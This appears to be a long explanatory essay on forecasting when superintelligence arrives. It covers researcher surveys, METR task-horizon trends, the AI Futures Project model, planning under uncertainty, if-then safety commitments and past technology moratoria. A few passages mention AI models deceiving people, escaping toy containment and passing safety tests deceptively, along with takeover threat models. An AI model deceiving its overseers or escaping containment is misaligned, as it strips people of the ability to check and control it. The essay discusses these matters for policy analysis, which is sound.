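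A prediction with a vague target is harder to learn from, even after its date has passed. In 1960 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. That prediction looks like a failure, but it is unclear whether he meant human-level AI, because in the same passage he expected people to keep an advantage in work such as operating earth-moving equipment and dealing with customers face to face.

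Some of the steps to superintelligence are still unknown. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish grind, which is work that people already know how to do, from insight, which requires a new idea. Managers can estimate how long grind will take reasonably well, but insight is much harder to date. Armstrong and Sotala gave the example of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. In 2012 they would say only that its age suggested a proof was not imminent.

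Forecasters of AGI may not know which ideas are missing, or whether any are, whereas mathematicians working on the Riemann hypothesis know what they have to prove. McCarthy said in 1977 that AI needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first, and that it would take between five and 500 years. That range was too wide to be much use for planning, but it conveyed the uncertainty more honestly than a single year would have.

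Forecasts also affect how much effort people put into developing AI. After a critical report in 1973, the British government stopped funding AI research at all but two universities. In 1981 Japan announced a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers, and Britain restored the funding. A confident prediction of an early date can attract investment that helps it come true, or frighten governments into a ban that prevents it.

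Finally, many forecasts take the form of a story, and each added detail makes the whole story less likely to come true. Kurzweil's 1999 book includes conversations with an imaginary woman called Molly, who describes her life over the coming century. Armstrong and colleagues point out that even a vivid story is not evidence that the future will go that way.

Suppose somebody predicts that superintelligence will arrive by 2032 through five steps: companies find enough electricity, chips keep improving, AI takes over most AI research, the automated researchers discover a better way for machines to learn, and no government intervenes. If each step has an 80% chance of happening on time once the earlier ones have, the chance of all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Every step looks likely, but the whole story is twice as likely to fail as to come true. With ten such steps, the chance would be about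 11%.

The chance that superintelligence arrives by 2032 could be higher than 33%, because it could come in some way that the story leaves out. The same arithmetic can count against a late date. Suppose there are five independent routes to superintelligence, each with a 20% chance of succeeding by 2060. A sceptic could reasonably doubt each one, but the chance that all five fail is only 33%.

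## What surveys and forecasting models say now

Forecasters today have far more evidence than the researchers at Dartmouth had. AI Impacts has asked thousands of researchers for their forecasts, METR has compared AI systems with skilled people on the same tasks, and the AI Futures Project has modelled how AI could speed up its own development.

A survey shows what researchers believe, whether or not they have good reasons. METR's tests measure how well AI does on a chosen set of tasks, so predicting a date from them requires assuming that the trend in results will continue. A simulation calculates a date from its inputs, some of which are guesses.

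### What AI researchers expect

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes AI Impacts' autumn 2023 survey. Its 2,778 respondents had all recently published in one of six leading AI conferences or journals. The 2016 round had 352 respondents and the 2022 round about 700.

The main question was when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This standard is more demanding than AGI because it includes physical work and requires the machines to cost less than workers. Each respondent gave three dates, each with a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The averaged curve gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047.

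Between 2016 and 2022, the 50% date moved only from 2061 to 2060. It then moved 13 years earlier over the next year, which included the launches of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The researchers were apparently reacting to progress that most of them had not foreseen.

In previous surveys, the expected date had sometimes moved later. *Forecasting AI Progress* describes a 2019 survey that also gave 2060 for human-level AI. Among respondents who had also answered in 2016, the combined forecast moved from 2062 to 2076, but the group was too small for the change to be statistically significant.

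#### The effect of the wording

In 2023, AI Impacts asked other respondents when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Their answer was 2116, but it should have been close to the 2047 forecast for tasks, since an occupation is made up of tasks. The gap was also more than 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 rounds.

Grace and colleagues do not know why the answers to the two questions differ. Before answering the question about occupations, people estimated when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers would be automated, and named a job they expected to be among the last. Thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem harder. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, which may also have affected their answers.

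The forecasts also depend on how the question is asked. Half the respondents said how many years it would take for the chance to reach 50%, and the others gave the chance for fixed periods, such as 20 years. For machines that can do every task, the first group's answers implied a wait of 17 years and the second group's implied 34. Grace and colleagues gave the two equal weight because nobody knows which is more accurate, so their estimate of 2047 is a compromise between about 2040 and 2057.

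Knowing the technology well does not make researchers good at predicting when it will advance. They predicted that AI would prove research-level theorems many years later than it did. When asked which jobs would be among the last to be automated, they most often named jobs in computing and mathematics, the fields where AI has since advanced fastest.

### METR's task horizon

METR times skilled people as they attempt a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has AI systems attempt the same tasks. For each system, it fits a curve showing how the chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. The task horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which the curve crosses 50%. The system may need much less time.

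Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report task horizons of up to 27 hours for public models in November 2026, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The longest task horizon in March 2025 was about an hour. They estimate that the task horizon now doubles every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold a year.

METR's older estimate was a doubling every seven months, or roughly threefold a year. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at around 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once companies were already using a large share of their computing power for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). METR's figures showed no sign of this slowdown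 by November.

#### How assumptions move the date

To turn the trend into a date, a forecaster has to choose how long a task AI must be able to do and how fast the task horizon will grow until then. A year of full-time work is about 2,000 hours. Going from 27 hours to 2,000 takes about 6.2 doublings (log₂(2,000/27)), and reaching 100 work-years takes about 12.9.

| Target | If the task horizon doubles every 3.6 months | If it doubles every 7 months |
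|---|---|---|
| One work-year | 22 months (autumn 2028) | 43 months (mid-2030) |
| 100 work-years | 46 months (autumn 2030) | 90 months (spring 2034) |

The dates differ by more than five years, although they all start from the same measurement. Nobody knows which target would be enough to automate AI research, let alone produce superintelligence.

Errors in the starting point matter less. METR uses the average time of the people who succeeded at a task, which ignores those who failed. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with more realistic uncertainty about these human times. A systematic error could make the task horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. At 3.6 months per doubling, a factor of 2.3 moves the dates in the table by about four months. The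 doubling time could also be wrong if METR's harder tasks went to more skilled people, but this possible bias remains untested.

Doubling a task's length also does not always make it harder by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were only slightly harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes, but above 30 minutes, difficulty rose fairly steadily with each doubling. A system whose time horizon rose from three minutes to 30 had therefore improved much less than one whose horizon rose from 30 minutes to five hours. The steady rise supports METR's scale for the longer tasks already tested, but cannot show that the scale will hold for tasks that take a year.

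### Benchmark tasks and real work

METR can score its main tasks automatically, and AI companies can train their systems on tasks of the same kind. Much of AI research, such as deciding which idea to pursue, is harder to score, so METR also asked models to design new tests of AI. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the designs useful. But they rated the newest models' work borderline acceptable, whereas models' work a year earlier had been clearly too poor.

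OpenAI studied its own researchers' use of coding agents, which are AI systems that carry out programming work by themselves, in *Research acceleration* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these estimates of how often the agents finished a job without human help:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
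| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The 50% point in October was therefore roughly two hours, less than a tenth of METR's highest figure. But the agents were improving quickly. In both months, doubling the length of the job lowered the success rate by 10 or 11 percentage points. Between March and October, the rate rose by 22 or 23 points for both lengths, equivalent to about two doublings of job length in seven months, which is almost exactly METR's pace. The calculation is rough, and researchers may have changed which jobs they gave the agents.

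If real work lags behind METR's tasks by a constant factor of 13, it reaches each milestone only about 13 months later. Slower growth would cause a much longer delay, and the technology writer Ramez Naam thinks there is evidence of it. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) reports that benchmark-based estimates of the length of task agents complete 80% of the time were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's internal figure also grew much more slowly from June to October than those estimates implied.

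Both findings could be right if agents are quickly learning to complete long jobs some of the time but only slowly becoming reliable. A company would need that reliability to do without human researchers. OpenAI's estimates of success also vary with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. Naam has almost no data from Anthropic, though, and Anthropic's systems may be further ahead.

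### How the AI Futures Project's model works

A trend line leaves out the possibility that AI will speed up its own development. The AI Futures Project became known for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. The group now uses a simulation that follows a leading AI company through several milestones:

- An automated coder is AI so useful that the company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.
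- A superhuman AI researcher is AI so good at research that the company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI.
- A top-expert-dominating AI is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

In the simulation, progress depends on computing power and on research, which people and AI do together. Better AI does more of the research, which produces better AI. The forecasters give each uncertain input a range of values, run the simulation many times and count how often each milestone arrives by a given date. They assume that nobody deliberately slows development, so their dates estimate when each milestone becomes technically possible.

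One of the most important inputs is how capable AI must be before it can replace a company's programmers. The forecasters first expressed this as a task horizon. In December 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo thought a horizon of three years would be enough, while Eli Lifland estimated about 125 years. At the 5.5-month doubling time they then assumed, the horizon would take 5.4 doublings, or about two and a half years, to grow from three years to 125. That is nearly the whole difference between their dates for the automated coder.

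Partly for this reason, the group gave more weight in the summer of 2026 to coding uplift, which is how many times faster programmers work with AI. The simplest forecast based on uplift assumes that the extra speed doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo supposed that programmers already worked twice as fast, that the extra speed doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a twentyfold speed-up. Going from twofold to twentyfold means the extra speed grows from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. If programmers were only 20% faster at the start, it would take 33 months. If they were four times as fast, as Anthropic's staff reported in an internal survey, it would take 13 months.

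#### Whether the trend must speed up

The forecasters also expect the task horizon METR measures to grow faster than exponentially. They argue that steady doubling can't continue indefinitely if AI eventually outperforms people on tasks of every length, because its task horizon would have to become infinite at some point, and doubling never gets it there.

They explained this on the AI Futures Project's blog with a simple model. Suppose an AI starts a project 100 points ahead of a person but gains only five points an hour, while the person gains ten. The person catches up after 20 hours, so the AI is better at projects shorter than that. If the AI improves to nine points an hour, the person needs 100 hours to catch up, and if it improves to 9.9, the person needs 1,000. At ten points an hour, the person never catches up.

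One reader, a physicist, objected that AI does not need an infinite task horizon to be superhuman. A software engineer may do only about ten years of actual programming in a career, so AI that could reliably do ten years' work would already be superhuman. Extra time also usually brings diminishing gains, for both people and machines.

The objection is a good argument against the trend becoming infinite, but the trend could still speed up for several years. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, starting from 3.6 months, AI would reach 100 work-years in 27 months instead of 46. We can't yet tell from METR's data whether this will happen.

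### How the forecasts have moved

The table lists the median dates Kokotajlo and Lifland have given since *AI 2027* came out. The milestones differ, and the one in the last row is harder to reach than an automated coder.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI, loosely defined | 2028 | Early 2030s |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
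| Spring 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

Even in April 2025, both expected events to take longer than in their scenario. Later that year they moved their dates further into the future, mainly because in the new model AI speeds up research less before it can do all the coding. They were not responding to a disappointing new system.

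The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates earlier again because new models had continued the fast trend and METR's revised tests also showed faster growth. Kokotajlo shortened the assumed doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 months, and Lifland shortened it to 4.5 months. Kokotajlo also cut the task horizon required for an automated coder from three years to one because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 seemed so impressive. At four months per doubling, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

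#### The November revision

The biggest change followed METR's report on Anthropic in November 2026. METR estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, concluded that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even the version of their model with the most aggressive inputs had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November. They now all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Several methods gave similar dates for the superhuman AI researcher:

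| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's judgement about what research to do | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Run the simulation and keep only the futures with the observed acceleration | February 2027 |

The agreement among these dates is less reassuring than it looks, because much of the evidence comes from one company, Anthropic. If METR has overestimated the acceleration there, several of the dates are too early for the same reason. Outsiders cannot properly check METR's estimate, because Anthropic had METR remove the most informative evidence from the published report.

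Lifland and colleagues threw out most of the simulation's possible futures because they did not match the acceleration, then took their date from the few that did. That is a reasonable way to use new evidence if the model is basically sound. But the acceleration was so unlikely under the model that something in the model may be wrong, and Lifland and colleagues could not establish what.

### Who else changed their mind

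The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made an even larger revision. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and thinks it could happen as early as 2027. Patel had watched AI advance in fields where a computer can check the answers, such as mathematics, and came to think AI research would go the same way. Automated researchers could then fit many years of progress into one.

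The alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks there is a one-in-three chance that, if nobody slows down, a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano also sees a 50% chance that going ahead at full speed ends disastrously.

Ege Erdil has moved too, from expecting full automation in about three decades to a median of 2040. Erdil also gives a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029, which is compatible with that median because the other 80% is spread over many later years. Erdil and Kokotajlo have very different medians, but they differ less on whether the next two years could be dangerous.

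Companies also publish dates. In an earlier report with the same main title, from September 2026, OpenAI said it had met its goal of building an automated research intern by that month. It is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI is spending money to reach this target, so the date is better evidence of the company's plans than of how hard the remaining problems are.

### How precise the dates are

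Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to 2027 within a year, even though the milestone became harder. Forecasters should revise their dates when the evidence changes, but a median that can move so far so quickly is a poor guide to the exact year. The full range of probabilities is more useful because it may change much less. For example, a forecaster whose median moved to the end of 2027 might only have raised the chance of an automated coder by then from 30% to 50%.

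Some of the movement comes from forecasters reconsidering what they already knew. In the LessWrong comments on the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, one participant first placed their dates between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's. After thinking more carefully, they moved to slightly later dates, close to Lifland's, and said their views "aren't that stable on reflection".

In 2025 the AI Futures Project moved its dates later, but every revision in 2026 made them earlier, and Patel's forecast also moved earlier. Forecasters who expect their next date to be earlier should move it now, so these repeated revisions may mean the forecasters were too slow to accept that progress had sped up. But they all watch the same models and read the same METR reports, so their revisions are not independent evidence.

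A quick revision can also go too far. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest task horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, most likely between 15 and 40. Within two months METR estimated 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with a margin of error from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) therefore called the January forecast much too conservative. METR's highest figure in November was 27 hours, close to Cotra's January forecast, although the new tasks make the comparison inexact.

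Kokotajlo and Erdil have made predictions for 2027 that people can check within 13 months. According to Patel, Kokotajlo expects superintelligence that year. Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed.

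## What an unknown date means for urgency

People have to act before forecasters agree on a year, if they ever do. What they should hurry to do depends on whether they think it is urgent to build superintelligence, because people are dying, or to prepare for it by solving alignment, passing laws and negotiating treaties. The earlier superintelligence is likely to arrive, the stronger the case for hurrying to prepare and the weaker the case for hurrying to build it.

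### Hurrying to build and hurrying to prepare

Suppose superintelligence will arrive in 2029 if nobody speeds it up or slows it down. An eighty-year-old woman has a good chance of living to see it, so speeding it up would do little for her. At the 2025 death rate, launching it now instead of in three years could prevent at most about 190 million deaths. That is an enormous number, but launching now would leave no more time to prepare.

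If superintelligence will arrive in 2066 instead, the woman will almost certainly die first, and so will about 2.5 billion other people if the death rate stays the same. Halving the wait could prevent half of those deaths and would still leave twenty years to prepare. So for someone who counts only people now alive, a late date gives a much stronger reason to speed up than an early one does. On the impersonal view, neither date gives much reason to hurry, because a delay of a few decades loses so little of the future.

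Not knowing when superintelligence will arrive makes preparation more urgent, because preparing too early wastes some money and effort, but preparing too late may leave no chance to correct the mistake. The same uncertainty is a weaker reason to build it faster, since someone who fears a long wait can watch for stalled progress and push for more speed in 2035 if it has stalled by then.

Some people treat an early date as a reason to build superintelligence, arguing that if a rival will have it in three years, a careful company should build it first. That argument is about who should build superintelligence, and companies that act on it may bring the date closer for everyone.

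### A range of a century

Toby Ord's essay *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, March 2026) argues that most people should plan for the whole range of plausible dates for transformative AI, instead of asking whether short or long timelines are right. He loosely defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. He chose this threshold because most plans need to take effect before the world reaches it.

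Individual forecasters already give wide ranges. When Ord wrote, Daniel Kokotajlo thought 2028 was the most likely year for AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but gave it only a 27% chance of arriving by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% range ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. In 2023, Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil each forecast when AI could replace 99% of remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but their ranges overlapped a lot.

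The range for the whole field is wider still. Epoch AI summarised the leading forecasts in 2023, and each had an 80% range at least fifty years wide. Ord thinks this disagreement should itself make people less certain, because anyone who settles on a narrow range has to assume that most of the well-informed people who disagree are wrong. His median is 2038, and his 80% range runs from three to 100 years away.

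Several forecasters have moved their dates earlier since March, so a range copied from that essay may now be too late. In a July interview, Ord still gave 2038 as his median, though he said he could not rule out transformative AI within nine months. The range is wide partly because the target is vague. AI might double the rate of progress years before it could take over the world, or the other way round.

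A forecast given as a single year leaves out most of the forecaster's uncertainty. Ord calculated that Kokotajlo's forecast gave a 28% chance that AI would match top experts during the current US presidential term, 35% for the next term, 13% for the one after and 24% for later. On that forecast, a government that planned only for the most likely term would have a 65% chance of being wrong. Most people who hear "four years" also take it to mean roughly three to five, but the forecaster may think there is a 10% chance that it will take more than 25.

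Some disputes about timelines may arise because people describe different parts of the same range. On Ord's forecast, for example, AI could transform the world within a few years, but ten or twenty years is more likely.

### The mayor and the volcano

A minister who hears that experts don't know the date may feel free to assume a convenient one. Ord compares this minister to a mayor who learns that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as usual because the experts also think it may not erupt.

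In the July interview, Ord said a sensible mayor would prepare for both an early and a late eruption. The town needs an evacuation plan now, because an eruption within a year would leave no time to build defences. If the eruption comes in ten years, earthworks could divert the lava, but only if the builders start early. Ord listed treating "we don't know" as permission to carry on as usual among 14 common mistakes about timelines.

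Waiting for experts to agree is no better. Ord expects the uncertainty to last until transformative AI is almost here, when governments will have time only for crude, hasty measures.

Ord also considers it a mistake to choose the plan that minimises regret. Someone who sets out to spend five years building an institution will feel foolish if AI makes it useless in the fourth, but it may still have been the best choice given what they knew. He also thinks that each person doesn't need to prepare for every date, as long as somebody is working on each plausible one.

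### Work that takes years

Founding a research field, training students or rising through a government department may achieve little for several years but a great deal afterwards. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to plan, write, publish and have an effect. He puts the chance of transformative AI in that time at about one in five, so a book he started now would keep about 80% of its expected value. Someone who put that chance at 50% would expect the book to keep only half.

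Work that takes years to pay off can still be worth choosing even if the chance of AI arriving first halves its expected value. In 2009 Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give much more to charity and has since gained over 10,000 members. Ord thinks its members have together had thousands of times the impact he would have had alone. When someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, he guesses that it remains the best about half the time after allowing for an early arrival of AI.

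But his examples are all successes. Most new organisations and books have far less influence, so anyone using this argument should also count the likely failures.

If transformative AI comes late, it will arrive in a very different world. By 2035 the United States will have held two more presidential elections, today's leading AI companies may have collapsed, and China may be making its own advanced chips. Ord therefore advises people to rely less on plans that suit only present conditions, and not to give up their principles to please whoever is in charge now.

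Research may be useful even if nobody finishes it in time. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* points out that people could hand an incomplete research programme to AI systems able to continue it. Without such a programme, people would have to rely more on the AI's judgement about what to study. Handing over the research helps only if people can trust the AI's work, which Yudkowsky and Soares doubt.

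### Why effort may count for more if the date is early

Many people accept that the range of possible dates is wide and still think most AI safety work should assume an early one. If superintelligence arrives in 2028, few people will have worked on making it safe, so each person's work matters more. Researchers today also know roughly which companies would build it by then, with what methods and under which governments. By 2045 many more people will probably be working on the problem, and much of today's research may concern the wrong kind of system.

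Whether this is a good enough reason depends on the odds. Suppose there is a 30% chance of an early date and a 70% chance of a late one, and that each hour of work helps in only one of the two cases. The expected value of an hour is the good it would do if its date came true, multiplied by 0.3 for the early date or 0.7 for the late one. Early-date work is the better choice only if an hour of it would do more than 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, times as much good in its case as an hour of late-date work would do in the other.

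Work that prepares for early superintelligence often helps even if superintelligence comes late. MacAskill and Mia Taylor note in Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) that a research community built for an early date can turn to other problems if the date passes. If early-date work did half as much good in the late case as work designed for that case, it would need to be only about 1.2 times as effective if superintelligence came early.

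An essay in the newsletter Multiplier applies this reasoning to a career choice. Someone could start policy work in January 2027, or first spend two years on a master's degree and then be 40% more effective each year until the end of 2036. The essay divides the future according to when people will make the most important decisions about AI, using rough shares that Ryan Greenblatt endorsed. It then triples the weight of work done before 2029 and cuts the weight of work done after 2036 to a third.

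| Period | Share of important decisions | Weight per unit of work | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029 to 2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033 to 2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

Without the weights, someone who starts work immediately is present for 60% of the important decisions by the end of 2036. Someone who takes the degree is present for 45%, but being 40% more effective makes that equivalent to 63%, so the degree is slightly better. With the weights, the figures become 87% and about 60%, and the degree is clearly worse.

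The weights come from an internal survey that asked a slightly different question, and the essay says they may be totally wrong. But in this example, starting work at once is better with any weight above 1.2 for the years before 2029, not just a weight of three.

#### Different answers for researchers and funders

MacAskill and Taylor think the argument for early dates leaves out what people could gain from more time. They compare worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. The effective altruism movement, which has long been concerned about AI risk, has grown by about 10% to 25% a year. At that pace, it would be two to six times as large at the end of 2035 as at the end of 2027, and its members would probably understand the problem better.

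They also consider how good the future would be if people prevented an AI takeover, since a small group might still seize power or a war might wreck civilisation. They estimate that the future would be worth 30% to 50% more if automation came in 2035 than if it came in 2027, mainly because a very fast transition makes it easier for a few people to take control. They also estimate that the future would be worth less if automation came in 2045 than in 2035, mainly because they expect authoritarian governments to have more influence by then.

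On these figures, lowering the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case would do as much good as lowering it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case. MacAskill and Taylor find it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately could achieve the larger reduction in the 2027 case. Funders would find this harder, because a field can't usefully absorb tens of billions of dollars in a year or two. MacAskill and Taylor advise funders to concentrate on dates closer to 2035, and tentatively suggest that people trying to improve what follows a safe transition should focus on dates such as 2045.

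MacAskill and Taylor admit that their percentages are guesses, and that the earliest date might have come out best if they had made them on another day. Their distinction between researchers and funders depends less on those guesses, because money and skilled people are scarce at different times.

### The early tail or the median

Someone who has to plan around one date could choose the median, or an earlier date that is less likely but more dangerous. Suppose again that superintelligence has a 30% chance of coming early, and that the risk of failure is 20% if it comes early and 5% if it comes late. Early failures then add 6 percentage points to the total risk and late ones add 3.5, so almost two-thirds of the risk comes from the less likely date.

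Delaney's *What timelines to act on* suggests that the median catastrophe might happen at around the 20th percentile of the timeline, the date by which AI has only a 20% chance of arriving. If so, people who most want to prevent a catastrophe should plan for AI to arrive well before the median date.

A pessimist could conclude the opposite. If the failure risk is 95% for an early launch and 60% for a late one, superintelligence comes late in about 95% of the futures where humanity succeeds. It may then be better to prepare for those futures than for a nearly hopeless early launch. But a high risk is a reason to give up on the early case only if work there can't lower it much.

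Delaney finds the reasons for planning early a bit stronger and tentatively suggests planning for the 30th percentile, which on Ord's forecast falls somewhere between 2031 and 2038. Switching from early plans to late ones is also easier than the reverse, because a late date leaves time to change course. Delaney still thinks people at leading AI companies should focus on much earlier dates than schoolchildren should, even if they all believe the same forecast.

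### When the date passes

People who warn of an early date may lose credibility if nothing happens. The AI Futures Project had this problem before 2027 began. In November 2025 Kokotajlo said that progress was somewhat slower than in the *AI 2027* scenario and that he now expected AGI around 2030. Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, wrote in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that national policy had rested on a fantasy. He also said that the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan was angry at having been misled.

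Some of the criticism was based on a misunderstanding. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) explains that the group had never been confident of 2027, and its forecasters' medians were already later than 2027 when it published the scenario. Several newspapers compared the year the group had originally considered most likely with new medians or model results, which made the change look bigger than it was. But a scenario with a year in its title was always likely to mislead readers, and Ord expects more trouble of this kind during 2027.

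The scenario now looks less mistaken than it once did. In mid-2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* estimated that AI was progressing at roughly 70% to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. At 75% of that pace, AI would be able to replace a leading company's programmers in mid-2027.

Marcus had also confidently predicted that AGI would not arrive during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. If he is wrong, people who believed him may have no time to prepare. If those who warned of an early date are wrong, people will have prepared sooner than they needed to and may ignore the next warning. That could be very harmful if the danger is real but arrives later than predicted.

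Forecasters can reduce this problem by giving a range. "One chance in five by 2031, and even odds by 2038" is harder to remember than a single year, but nobody could call it false in 2028. People may also lose less trust if AI keeps visibly improving, since they would have less reason to think the warnings were unfounded.

Some campaigners would rather talk less about dates. The leader of PauseAI US, which wants to halt development of the most advanced models until it is safe to proceed, argues in *Enough about AI timelines* that a plan is probably too fragile if every small change in the forecasts affects it. That argument works for a campaign that would want the same thing whether the date was 2028 or 2040, but it doesn't help someone deciding whether to spend two years on a master's degree.

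### Triggers in place of dates

A plan can be tied to an event instead of a year. In the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Holden Karnofsky describes promises to adopt particular safeguards if an AI model has a particular capability. For example, a company might promise that if tests show a model could help someone make a biological weapon, it won't release the model until it has strong protections against misuse.

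The same promise applies whether the capability appears in 2027 or 2040. People who expect a late date give up little by agreeing, since they expect the condition to stay unmet for years. People who expect an early date get protection when they think it will be needed. A 2024 article in Transformer, a publication about AI policy, recommended such promises because people can agree on them while disagreeing about the risks.

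Choosing the capability is harder, because a trigger set too low would stop harmless systems and one set too high would take effect only after the damage. One criterion the Carnegie Endowment (2024) proposes is a plausible account of how a model with that capability would endanger society if a company released it widely without safeguards.

Policies based on triggers still need forecasts, because safeguards take time to build. Suppose, for illustration, that a government decided a task horizon of 1,000 hours would be dangerous and needed a year to prepare. If the task horizon keeps growing about tenfold a year, the government would have to start preparing at 100 hours. At METR's older estimate of roughly threefold growth a year, it could wait until about 300 hours.

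Anthropic published the first company policy of this kind in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes how the policy defined capability levels and the safeguards each would require. The company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, and these became a basis for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

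Triggers are useful only if people act when the condition is met. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* imagines what someone might have written in 2020: pause AI development if a model appears to deceive people, breaks out of containment in a toy example or shows some ability to act independently. Models have since done all of these things, and development has continued. People could argue that almost any trigger was too low once a profitable model had set it off. They could argue this about the imagined triggers, since a model that escapes from a toy environment may be quite harmless.

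A company can also change its own promises. Anthropic (2026) released the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the person who led the rewrite acknowledges that the new version moves away from "hard commitments". The company had always reserved the right to revise the policy, especially if competitors made no similar promises, but it had let people think it had committed to pausing. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz accepts that breaking a promise can be the right decision, but he still holds the company responsible for making promises it was inevitably going to break.

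Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had reached version 3.4 by July 2026. Its main sections cover industry-wide recommendations, a safety roadmap, risk reports and governance. An appendix contains notes on the original safety levels.

Governments could also use triggers to decide when to allow superintelligence. A law might permit a launch once developers had passed certain tests, which would partly address Matthew Barnett's fear that nobody would end a pause. But its drafters would have to decide in advance how much evidence of safety was enough, without demanding proof that nobody could supply or accepting tests that a deceptive system could pass.

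## What happened when people tried to slow AI down

Delaying superintelligence for safety tests would mean holding back a technology that many companies want to sell. People have held back other technologies for periods of seven months to almost 30 years.

### Genes, bombs and clones

In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten other American biologists asked scientists everywhere to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. One worry was that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might spread among people. Laboratories complied. At a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, about 140 participants agreed that most of the work could resume under safety rules. In 1982 American regulators approved insulin made by engineered bacteria.

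As with AI, some of the researchers raised the alarm themselves. But few companies had money at stake in 1974, and biologists could make the experiments safer by using weakened bacteria that hardly survived outside the laboratory. Nobody has found an equally simple way to contain a very capable AI system.

The moratorium on nuclear testing is closer to the present competition over AI, because it involved rivals who distrusted each other. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing in November 1958 while they negotiated a treaty. France, which had made no such promise, exploded its first bomb in February 1960. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, after 34 months, and exploded the largest bomb in history the next month. Each side could at least detect big atmospheric explosions from far away, but a training run in another country's data centre would be much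 harder to detect.

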